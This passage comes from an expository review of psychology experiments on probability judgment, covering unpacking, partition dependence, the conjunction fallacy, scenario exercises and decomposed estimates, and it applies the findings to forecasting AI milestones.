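In a second test, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. The four outcomes cover every possibility, but the averages add up to 164%.

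Being the subject of a question isn't enough to inflate a probability judgment. Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 medical students. Half judged the chance that the patient would survive his hospital stay, and half judged the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. Judgments were inflated when an unspecified alternative included several possibilities, as support theory predicts.

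Lists can also influence decisions. Another 148 medical students read about a patient with fever and headache and considered whether to order a brain scan. The case description ended with a remark that many diagnoses were possible. When it mentioned only sinusitis as an example, 20% of the students ordered the scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did.

In *Cognition in the woods*, Hill (2012) had the same people judge the whole, then its parts, and then the whole again, which comes closer to how forecasters use a list. The participants were 32 men at a search and rescue conference, all with formal training in search planning. Each saw a map and a story about a missing deer hunter, and judged the probability that the hunter was inside a marked search area and the probability that he was somewhere else. Half of them then judged the probability of each of five segments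 of the search area, one at a time. The others did the same for five ways the hunter could have left it. Finally, everyone judged the first two probabilities again.

| | Whole, first judgment | Sum of the five parts | Whole, second judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the area (group that judged segments) | 0.82 | 1.07 | 0.85 |
| Outside the area (group that judged exits) | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.22 |

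Thinking through five exits raised the planners' direct estimate that the hunter had left the area by only 0.03, but the probabilities they gave the five exits added up to nearly four times their original estimate. A forecaster who lists the ways an AI milestone could happen may therefore get a much higher probability by adding up the separate estimates than by reading over the list and then estimating the whole directly.

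Of the 32 planners, 25 gave judgments of the parts that added up to more than their first judgment of the whole, but only 11 raised that first judgment afterwards. Experience did not help. Eight of the 16 more experienced planners raised their judgment, compared with three of the 16 less experienced ones, though the difference could be chance. Hill cites a 2003 study that found subadditivity in 65% of physicians estimating the causes of a patient's chest pain.

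### When a list lowers the judgment

Support theory implies that replacing a general description with a list can never make an event seem less likely, but several experiments contradict this. In 1997 Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky, who supported the theory, asked people for a single probability of a listed event. They predicted that listing would raise the probability in three problems and found that it did in two. In one of those two, people gave a higher probability to "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to a trial not ending in a guilty verdict.

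Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States short descriptions, such as one of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. One group judged how likely it was that Sarah hated some types of pets. A second group was asked about "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and a third about "horses or some other types of pets". All three questions describe the same event, because "some other types of pets" covers every type not named.

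Across all the descriptions, the general version averaged 56.2. Adding examples that people found typical, like the tarantulas, made no real difference (57.3). Adding untypical examples, like the horses, lowered the average to 44.6. This drop is superadditivity, the reverse of what support theory predicts.

Two more groups spent a minute studying a word list that included the typical or untypical examples, as if for a memory test, and then judged the general version. Their averages were 55.1 and 55.0, about the same as without the word list. So the examples changed people's judgments only when they were part of the description being judged.

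Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) confirmed the pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*. Naming typical cases had no effect on people's probability judgments, while naming untypical cases lowered them. For example, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from a disease. The researchers proposed that people interpret a category narrowly, so the word "disease" makes them think of typical members such as cancer and heart disease. On this explanation, when the question names less common diseases, people think of those instead of the typical ones.

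This account also predicts the direction of the effect. Typical examples change little, because people would have thought of them anyway. Untypical examples replace the cases people would have thought of, so they lower the judgment if they have less support than those cases and raise it if they have more. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai report in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment* that later experiments supported these predictions for estimates of spending and of how long tasks take.

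In their own four experiments, with 1,115 participants, people also gave higher probabilities when the examples in a description were varied than when they were similar, probably because varied examples call more of the category to mind. For instance, people judged an Italian businessman more likely to travel to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". In a pilot study, the average for descriptions without any examples fell between the two.

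In six studies, Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found that listing the cases often made an event seem less likely, especially when the cases already came easily to mind. People found the longer description harder to take in and treated that difficulty as a sign that the event was improbable. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that an outcome can also seem less likely when people see a list of its causes, each of which is improbable.

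These results apply when people give a single probability for a longer description. When people judge each part separately, most still give probabilities that add up to more than their probability for the whole. A forecaster who gives one number for "AGI by 2035, whether by simulating a human brain, through quantum computing or in some other way" may well go lower than someone who reads only "AGI by 2035", because most people would think first of larger language models, which the longer description doesn't mention. A forecaster who gives each route its own number and adds them is much more likely to end up higher.

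Even the rule that two complementary probability judgments add up to 1 has exceptions. In 1999, Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz found that such pairs can add up to less than 1 when people see little evidence for either side, as Hadjichristidis and colleagues point out.

### The pull towards equal shares

Some of the effect of a list comes from the number of items on it. People who know nothing about n possibilities tend to give each a probability of 1/n. When people know more, their estimates are still pulled towards 1/n, an effect called partition dependence.

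Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich demonstrated partition dependence in 2003 with questions about the weather. They asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first wording suggests two cases, Sunday hotter or not hotter, while the second suggests seven, one for each day. Answers were closer to 1/2 for the first question and closer to 1/7 for the second. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a later replication project, counts the experiment among the classic demonstrations of the effect.

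Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found the same bias when analysts ask people to divide probability among a set of categories. They attribute this to people starting from equal shares, which they call an "ignorance prior", and adjusting too little for what they know. Greater knowledge of the subject weakened the bias but did not remove it, and even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

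The explanation can be written as a formula. If p is what the forecaster would say without the pull, n the number of categories and λ the weight on the forecaster's own view, the stated probability of one category is

λp + (1 − λ)/n

If a question splits an event into k of its n categories, the event's equal share is k/n. This matters a lot for questions about dates. Suppose a forecaster's own probability that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2030 is 0.2, and λ is 0.7. The forecaster's answer then depends on the date ranges the survey offers.

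| Categories offered | Equal share for "by the end of 2030" | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030; later or never | 1/2 | 0.29 |
| 2027; 2028; 2029; 2030; later or never | 4/5 | 0.38 |
| By 2030; 2031–2040; 2041–2060; 2061–2100; later or never | 1/5 | 0.20 |

The value of λ is illustrative, but the pattern holds for any value below 1. A survey that splits the near future into single years will get higher near-term probabilities than one that splits the distant future into decades. The last row matches the forecaster's own view only because 0.2 is an equal share of five categories. The distortion is (1 − λ)(1/n − p), which is close to zero when the forecaster considers the categories about equally likely.

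*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* starts from a model of this kind and examines ways to reduce the bias for quantities such as dates. Subtracting the answer for one date from the answer for a later date removes part of the bias. If the same forecaster's own view is 0.5 for the milestone by 2040, a yes-or-no question on each date gives 0.29 for 2030 and 0.50 for 2040. Both answers contain the same added 0.15, which cancels in the subtraction. The difference, 0.21, is 0.7 times the forecaster's own figure of 0.30 for the years between. The probabilities of other ranges between two dates would shrink by the same factor, so their relative sizes would be right.

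The weights in scenario mixtures have the same problem, and the three-scenario questions that surveys put to AI experts encourage weights closer to a third each. The forecaster in the earlier example gives slow, moderate and rapid progress weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and arrives at 0.255 for the milestone. With λ at 0.7, the weights become 0.31, 0.45 and 0.24, and the forecast rises to 0.27. If the survey then splits rapid progress into "rapid" and "very rapid" without providing new information, the two together receive 0.29. The forecast rises to 0.30 if the milestone's chance remains 0.7 in both.

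The conditional forecasts may be affected too. *Partition-Edit-Count* proposes that people often judge conditional probabilities by dividing the possibilities into cases, removing those the condition rules out, and counting the rest. Suppose that three companies have chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being first to a milestone. If the favourite drops out, the third company's chance should rise to 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Someone who counts the two remaining companies would say 0.5. Participants' answers depended on how the researchers grouped the events, and a fourth study found that the account also applies when people have information that distinguishes the cases.

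The pull towards equal shares can't explain the whole result of the fault-tree experiment. The shortened tree had four categories, so an equal share would be 0.25, and a bias towards equal shares would put "all other problems" between 0.25 and the correct 0.47. The students gave it 0.14, and the mechanics gave it slightly less than 0.25. People apparently undervalue a vague category by more than this bias would produce.

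Participants could reasonably treat the categories as evidence, since designers who offer a separate box for each of the next four years presumably think the event could happen in any of them. Redelmeier and colleagues answered a similar objection by noting that their Tel Aviv physicians knew colleagues were judging the other outcomes, so no physician had reason to see the question as a hint. In other experiments, people still showed the unpacking effect when they knew that the researchers had chosen the focal possibility at random. When a survey's categories do reflect its designers' opinions, a forecaster who follows them adds those opinions to the forecast without noticing.

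Financial incentives don't remove the effect either. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, looked for partition dependence in markets, where a price can stand for a probability and traders lose money when they are wrong. They found it in controlled experiments, along with evidence consistent with it in markets on economic statistics and in betting on horse races. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* adds that the data included well-informed traders at major financial institutions and nine years of races. Another explanation might fit any one of the four studies, but Sonnemann and colleagues argue that no other theory fits all of them. Their field data also cover events with known outcomes, which most experiments on listing lack.

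### Checking the judgments against the truth

When two groups give different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. The fault-tree experiment didn't measure how often each problem keeps cars from starting, and its "correct" 0.47 for "all other problems" came only from other students' opinions. Shown the full tree, students attributed 26% of failures to the battery, while mechanics attributed 41% to it. The lost-hunter experiment also had no true answer to compare estimates with, because the hunter was fictional.

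The probabilities of four mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every case must sum to 1 and therefore average 0.25. The Tel Aviv physicians' separate judgments averaged 0.41, so they were too high by an average of 0.16, whatever happened to the patient. All four groups also gave probabilities above the frequencies published in the medical literature, which confirms that the judgments were too high.

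The same comparison shows that more coherent judgments are not necessarily more accurate. The medical students gave two judgments that added up to 99%, but they put the patient's chance of dying in hospital at 21%. The expert physicians' estimate of 14% was already above the published frequency, so the students' estimate was further from it.

Rescaling a list so that it adds up to 1 doesn't show whether listing makes estimates more accurate either. In Hill's experiment, the five segments and the five exits together covered every place the hunter could be, and their probabilities added up to 1.79. Dividing by 1.79 gives a 0.40 chance that he had left the search area, while the planners' direct estimates of that chance were below 0.2. Hill reports that long delays in finding a lost person most often happen because the person has left the area and the planners have been slow to extend the search.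 This suggests that direct estimates like these are too low in practice, and that the list of exits might have improved them. But the evidence comes only from searches with long delays, so it can't show how often lost people leave the area in general.

Slovic and colleagues also reported people's estimates of how many Americans died each year from 41 causes, some of which included others. The estimates for 14 individual diseases, from measles to heart disease and cancer, add up to about 84,000 deaths, close to the direct estimate of about 89,000 for all disease. Disease actually killed 1.74 million Americans a year, and the 14 diseases accounted for more than 1.3 million of those deaths. Both the sum and the direct estimate were about a twentieth of the true total for all disease.

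## Experiments on stories, chains of events and experts' scenario exercises

The experiments on lists concerned events that can happen in any of several ways. A scenario about AI usually tells a story as well, in which a company makes a discovery, the discovery speeds up research, and faster research leads to the milestone. Each event added to such a story can only make the whole less likely, because the futures in which A and B both happen are some of the futures in which B happens. This is the conjunction rule:

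P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

People often break it when the added event makes the story more convincing.

### Why a longer story can seem more likely

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) named this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". When Linda was described only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right. People had apparently judged how well each statement fitted the description, and feminism fitted it well.

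In forecasts, the added detail is more often a cause of the event. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether it was more probable that a man picked at random from a health survey had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of the students, 58% chose the second. When the question gave the age of an unrelated man instead, the error rate fell to 29%. Being over 55 helps to explain a heart attack, which seems to be why people judged the combination more probable.

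They then tested forecasts of real events. In April 1982, they asked half of 245 students for the probability that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. The other half judged the probability that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for a flood caused by a Californian earthquake.

The most relevant test for AI forecasting took place that July, at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The averages were 0.14% for the suspension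 alone and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension. (These are geometric means, which suit very small probabilities.)

Forecasters gave the longer story more than three times the probability of the shorter one, and their error was probably larger than that. If they thought an invasion of Poland accounted for half the risk of a suspension, they should have given the invasion and suspension together a probability of 0.07%, so their estimate was almost seven times too high.

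Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability of both together. A forecaster who reads about the invasion thinks about how the Americans would respond to one, arrives at a fairly high number, and doesn't reduce it enough for the chance that no invasion happens. The same could easily happen with a forecast such as "AI systems take over most AI research, and AGI arrives by 2035". AGI by 2035 seems likely if AI systems have taken over most AI research, so a forecaster may give something close to that conditional probability as the probability of both events.

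### What survives the objections

Some of the Linda results may come from people reading the question in a sensible way that the experimenters didn't intend. In a list that also includes "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", a reader could take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. This can't explain the Istanbul results. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group there saw only one statement, so nobody had a reason to read the statement about a suspension as "suspension but no invasion".

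Tversky and Kahneman also ran a test that didn't use the word "probability". Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which is closer to the die's mix of colours but can't appear unless the shorter one does too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence.

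The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that the fallacy, like other biases, disappears when people think in frequencies. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* reviews this argument. Tversky and Kahneman's own data partly support it. When the heart attack question asked for percentages, 65% of students made the error. This fell to 25% when the question asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. It fell to 31% when the question asked for the percentage of men over 55 before the percentage who were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. With both changes, it fell to 11%.

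The drop to 31% matters most here because a forecaster can estimate the probability of the missing part even when an event is unique and there are no cases to count. For example, a forecaster can write down the probability of an invasion before judging the probability of an invasion and a suspension together. This is a form of decomposition, and Tversky and Kahneman thought that decomposition and calculation gave some protection against the conjunction fallacy.

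A third objection to the Istanbul experiment is that reading about an invasion may have shown one group of forecasters a route to a diplomatic break that the other group had overlooked. Each forecaster could then have been coherent, and the lower number would be the mistaken one, because the short question didn't bring Poland to mind. Comparing two groups can't rule this out. But Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, so professional analysts had probably already thought about Poland. The objection also fails for the questions about heart attacks and die rolls, where the same person saw both versions. Neither the invasion nor the suspension happened in 1983, but this is little evidence of which forecast was more accurate, since both were below 1%.

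Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, describe the conjunction fallacy as a reliable finding of studies over at least 40 years, with rates that range from very low for some events to 80% or more for others.

### Imagining an outcome

A story can also change a forecast just by getting people to picture the outcome. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated the candidate they had imagined winning as more likely to win than the other group did.

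The effect depends on how easy the outcome is to picture. In 1985, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Those who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who struggled to imagine obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. This resembles the finding that a hard-to-read list of cases can make an event seem improbable.

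Scenario writing favours futures that make good stories. A plan's success is easy to narrate because each step leads to the next, while a careful plan can fail in many ways, each of them unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging probabilities through scenarios therefore makes success seem more likely than an equally probable failure. For example, a forecaster can easily picture an AI company releasing a system that does most office work by 2032. A decade's delay caused by a dozen minor problems is harder to picture, though it may be just as likely.

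### Judging a chain whole or multiplying its steps

People in these experiments judged the whole conjunction at once, whereas a forecaster who uses a chain judges each step and multiplies the probabilities. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict with the complaint that chains give answers that are too low.

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel used gambles to test how people judge the probability of several events combined. People could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although the probability of drawing seven reds is 0.9⁷, or 0.48. People also preferred the single draw at 0.5 to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which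 has a probability of 0.52. The high chance of red on each draw led people to overestimate the chance of seven in a row, and the low chance on each draw led them to underestimate the chance of getting at least one.

Later studies found much the same. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people for the probability that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half consistently gave an answer no higher than the probability of the least likely event, and the group as a whole greatly overestimated the probability that all three would happen. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, compared repeated and unique events, and events with and without causal links, and concluded that people use different strategies to reach their answers.

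Most of this research checks people's answers against one another. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, checked them against known probabilities. Twenty-nine students in Basel watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes, each with its own proportion of solid-coloured and striped marbles. They then estimated the chance of drawing each kind from one box and a particular pair from two boxes, with a bonus for accuracy.

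The students overestimated the probability of the pairs by 0.17 or 0.18 on average, and about half of their estimates broke the conjunction rule. But they underestimated likely single draws. In two boxes, 95% of the marbles were solid, and the average estimates of the chance of drawing a solid marble were 0.83 and 0.82. The students put the chance of drawing a striped marble from those boxes at 0.24 and 0.27, when it was 0.05.

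Nilsson and colleagues found that most students' answers for pairs fitted a weighted average of the two single probabilities better than a product. If p is the smaller of the two and q the larger, the rule is

estimate = βp + (1 − β)q

They set β at 0.8. An average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so someone who follows the averaging rule will almost always break the conjunction rule. Applying both methods to the students' average estimates for single draws gives the following.

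| True chances of the two draws | True chance of both | Students' estimates multiplied | Weighted average of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 and 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Multiplying gives the better answer in three of the four rows, often by a wide margin. It does worse only when both draws are nearly certain, which is when estimates that are not extreme enough distort the product most. With five draws at 0.95, the true chance is 0.77, but multiplying estimates of 0.83 gives 0.39. Averaging would give 0.83 for five draws or for fifty, so its answer is far too high for a long enough chain.

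Costello and Watts suggest that the timidity may arise because people apply the rules of probability to memories that contain random errors, which push estimates away from 0 and 1. An earlier version of this idea was less successful at explaining the conjunction fallacy. Nilsson and colleagues found that students who gave less consistent answers were no more likely to break the conjunction rule, which they took as evidence against random error as the main cause.

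After the students had seen a second round of draws, their estimates ranked the pairs more accurately (the correlation with the true values rose from 0.41 to 0.62), but the average overestimate barely changed. In a second experiment, giving people memory aids that showed the single probabilities did reduce the overestimation.

The draws were independent, so these experiments don't test the harder task of revising the probabilities of later steps on the assumption that earlier ones have succeeded. They do suggest that, unless the steps are nearly certain, a forecaster should trust the product of separate estimates over an impression of the whole story.

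### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts and comparing them with what happened. He had collected 82,361 by 2003, according to a 2007 review of his book, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The book divides the experts by thinking style. In LeCompte's summary, the open-minded, self-critical "foxes" consistently forecast better than the doctrinaire, rigid "hedgehogs".

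The exception came when Tetlock tested scenario exercises, a popular cure for overconfidence that consultants were selling. In these exercises, clients imagine a wider range of futures than they normally would and write a full story about what could lead to each one. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* describes how Tetlock gave his experts several alternative scenarios before they began their analysis, to see whether this would open their minds.

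In a 2006 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results of the exercises, which covered the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. For Canada, the experts explored increasingly specific paths, including one in which Quebec secedes and the rest of the country fragments, with the Maritime provinces trying to stay attached to Ontario while Alberta explores closer ties with the United States. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

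The foxes who specialised in the topic inflated their probabilities most. They could find something plausible in each scenario, and they knew enough to fill in the details. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss the odder scenarios, so their probabilities changed less. Overcoming Bias notes that in Tetlock's ordinary forecasts, by contrast, it was hedgehogs who did worse in their own fields than outside them.

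The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because it led experts to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is stronger evidence than a sum above 100%, which shows only that some of the probabilities are wrong. But it comes from only two subjects, and most of the futures that the experts elaborated were departures from the status quo. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only 50.6% to 49.4%. If Quebec had left Canada, raising the probability of secession would have looked like good judgment. An exercise that makes change seem more likely will make forecasts worse when little changes, but it may improve them when a lot does.

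Dividing every probability by 1.58 would make the total 100% again, but it would recover the original forecast only if the exercise had inflated every outcome by the same proportion. Suppose an expert starts with 0.7 for a united Canada and 0.3 for all the ways it could break up. After imagining the break-up in detail, the expert keeps the 0.7 but raises the combined probability of the break-up paths to 0.88, for a total of 1.58. Rescaling yields 0.44 for a united Canada and 0.56 for a break-up, so the forecast now favors a break-up because of the exercise.

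Tetlock found the same effect in judgments about the past. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow studied how professional observers of world politics think about ways that history might have gone differently. Experts with strong theories and a liking for settled explanations were more likely to deny that a known outcome had nearly gone the other way. Encouraging experts to imagine alternatives made them more open-minded, but the more effort they put into it, the greater the risk that they would give too much probability to too many scenarios. To counter this, Tetlock and Lebow proposed asking about the same outcome twice, once about what happened and once about what could have happened instead, and balancing the conflicting answers.

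By 2020, Tetlock was recommending scenarios for a different purpose, as a source of questions for forecasters. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes a proposal by Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic to attach a cluster of questions to each scenario. Forecasters estimate probabilities for these questions, which will soon have answers, and the answers give an early sign of which future is coming. For COVID-19, one scenario had the virus quickly brought under control and another had it lasting for years and undoing globalisation. A forecaster could help to tell them apart by estimating the chance that people would be getting an effective vaccine by the following spring.

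### Listing the steps of a task

Many questions about AI milestones are about when they will happen rather than whether they will, and listing the parts has a different effect on these forecasts. People commonly underestimate how long their tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer. *Backward planning* reports this planning fallacy for personal, academic and work tasks. One explanation is that people don't think of all the steps.

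In *If you don't want to be late, enumerate* (2004), Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people to estimate how long it would take to do their holiday shopping, get ready for a date, format a document or prepare food. Participants who first broke the task into its parts gave longer estimates, which reduced the usual underestimation. The effect was larger for tasks with more parts.

Later tests are less encouraging. Moher accepts the basic result in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* and examines how it depends on psychological distance, such as how far in the future the task is. Huang (2021) had online workers break down a to-do list in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy* and found no reduction in the planning fallacy. Carney (2023) reported on a research poster that listing the steps lengthened estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance rather than a lack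 of knowledge. Carney had not yet tested whether the longer estimates were closer to the actual completion times.

Lengthening an estimate makes it more accurate only when the original is too short. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. AI forecasters usually predict other people's projects, so a correction that helps students predict when they'll finish an essay could make the forecasters' dates too late. The correction is more likely to help engineers who are estimating their own projects.

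A forecaster who lists every step that must happen before AGI will probably name a later date, while one who gives a probability to each of several routes to AGI will probably name an earlier one. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore make different forecasts just by choosing different lists.

Adding up the median durations of successive steps can underestimate the total time, because a delay can be much longer than any time saved. Suppose three steps must follow one another, and each has a 50% chance of taking less than a year. If the durations are independent and each step is equally likely to finish in the next month however long it has already taken (an exponential distribution), the chance of completing all three within three years is only 34%, and the median total is about 3.9 years. If the steps can overlap, as building a data centre can overlap with designing the model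 that will train there, adding the durations can instead overestimate the total time.

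## Experiments that compare decomposed and direct estimates with known answers

The simplest way to test decomposition is to ask one group for a direct estimate, ask another group to estimate the parts, and compare both results with a known answer. Most of these experiments concern quantities, such as the number of car accidents in a year, and the few that concern probabilities have conflicting results.

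### Estimating a quantity from its parts

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 students at the Wharton business school. In each class, about half the students answered questions directly, and the rest answered the same questions broken into parts. Two of the researchers and another professor had chosen the parts without knowing the true answers.

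One question was how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Students in the direct group wrote down a single number. The others estimated six quantities from which the total could be calculated. A student might have estimated that there were 200 million Americans, that the average family had 3.5 people, that 70% of families had a camera, that 20% of those had a Polaroid, that each Polaroid owner used 8 packs, and that 60% of packs were colour film. That gives 57 million families, 40 million with cameras, 8 million with Polaroids, 64 million packs, and 38 million packs of colour film. The true figure was 51 million, so the student would be off by a factor of 1.3.

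Armstrong and colleagues measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true answer by the smaller. If the answer is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 are both off by a factor of 5. The table gives the median error for each of the three groups of about 50 students. The first group answered only three of the questions.

| Question | True answer | Median error, direct | Median error, in parts |
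|---|---|---|---|
| US families | 57 million | 1.3, 1.4 | 1.3, 1.2 |
| High school dropouts in a year | 2.69 million | 5.3, 5.4, 5.9 | 2.2, 2.3, 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 51 million | 21.1, 10.2, 5.1 | 2.1, 7.0, 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 1.8 billion | 103.2, 18.0, 9.0 | 2.1, 7.4, 5.7 |
| Postcards sent in a radio contest | 66.5 million | 831.3, 351.0 | 147.8, 184.7 |

Decomposed estimates had a larger median error than direct ones in only one of the 13 comparisons, and a significantly smaller one in nine. Decomposition helped most on the questions students knew least about. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of decomposed ones.

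The estimates of the parts don't have to be very accurate for decomposition to work. If six independent estimates are each typically off by a factor of 1.35, their product is typically off by a factor of about 2.1, which was the first group's median error on the film question. That group's direct estimates were off by a factor of 21.

Decomposition can still leave a large error when one part is as hard to estimate as the whole, as in the postcard question. A Philadelphia radio station had offered a free rock concert to the high school that sent in the most postcards about a brand of chewing gum. Students in the decomposed group estimated the area's population, the share in high school, the share of those who took part, and the number of cards each participant sent. If the area had 5 million people and 7% were in high school, the 66.5 million postcards sent would average 190 per high school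 student. Someone who used those population figures but guessed that one in five students took part and that each sent 50 cards would estimate 3.5 million, too low by a factor of 19.

Armstrong and colleagues also ran a small trial in which 11 students broke down two problems themselves. They did worse than 11 students who were given ready-made breakdowns, but the difference was not significant.

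### Large and unfamiliar numbers

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, argued that decomposition helps only when the answer is both uncertain and extreme. They first reanalysed the 1975 experiment and a similar one from 1988. Decomposition had improved accuracy on all nine problems with large and uncertain answers, but had no overall effect on the other six.

They then recruited 280 people through a University of Oregon newspaper and randomly assigned them to direct or decomposed versions of ten new problems, collecting 1,078 estimates. They counted an answer as extreme if it had seven or more digits. The errors below are geometric means of the same ratio.

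| Problem | True answer | Error, direct | Error, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
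| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition improved five of the six large estimates, but only three of the improvements were statistically significant. The average improvement was a little under fivefold, measured as the ratio of the direct error to the decomposed error. MacGregor and Armstrong report a gain of roughly 20-fold, but that figure is the median difference between the two errors. On the four small problems, decomposition roughly doubled the error on average, mainly because of the question about Argentine immigrants.

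Decomposition probably helped because people have little feeling for very large numbers and choose something that sounds reasonable. Half of the direct estimates of car accidents fell between 100,000 and 1.5 million, far below the true 24.1 million. The middle half of the decomposed estimates ran from 1.2 million to 63 million. The same problem affected the 1975 paper, which originally gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Other researchers cited the wrong figure for years without questioning it.

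The question about immigrants shows how a breakdown can make an estimate worse. People had to estimate the US population, a very large number, to reach a small one, and their median estimate of the population was off by a factor of almost two. Answers to the decomposed version also varied much more from person to person than direct answers did.

MacGregor and Armstrong also checked, for six of the problems, whether the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, judging by how much people's answers varied. The parts were easier for the coin, the presidents and the wheat, and decomposition helped with all of these except the presidents. The parts were not easier for *TV Guide*, the immigrants and the bank failures, and decomposition hurt all three. This test predicted the result for five of the six problems, while the size of the answer predicted it for four. Six problems are too few to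 show which rule is better, but the ease of the parts is more useful for AI milestones because the size rule, which counts the digits in the answer, can't be applied to a probability.

Decomposition barely improved people's judgment of their own accuracy. People who estimated directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% were. With decomposition, people expected 32.6%, and 9.0% were. They were slightly less overconfident because their confidence fell more than their accuracy did.

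*Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on decomposition in group discussions. The 240 participants answered general-knowledge questions alone, then discussed some of them online in groups of four. Half of the groups watched a video with instructions to break each problem into steps and recalculate, while the other half were instructed by video to share their first guesses and combine them. The decomposition groups made modestly smaller errors (a difference of 0.26 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.61), but their answers beat 73% of members' initial guesses, compared with 63% in the other groups.

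In another experiment with 160 people, decomposition reduced errors more when people did it together than when they did it alone. People in groups more often used phrases such as "too much" or "too little", which suggests that they were correcting one another's assumptions. No group was told to discuss the question and then make a new direct estimate, so the experiments don't separate the benefit of decomposition from that of thinking again.

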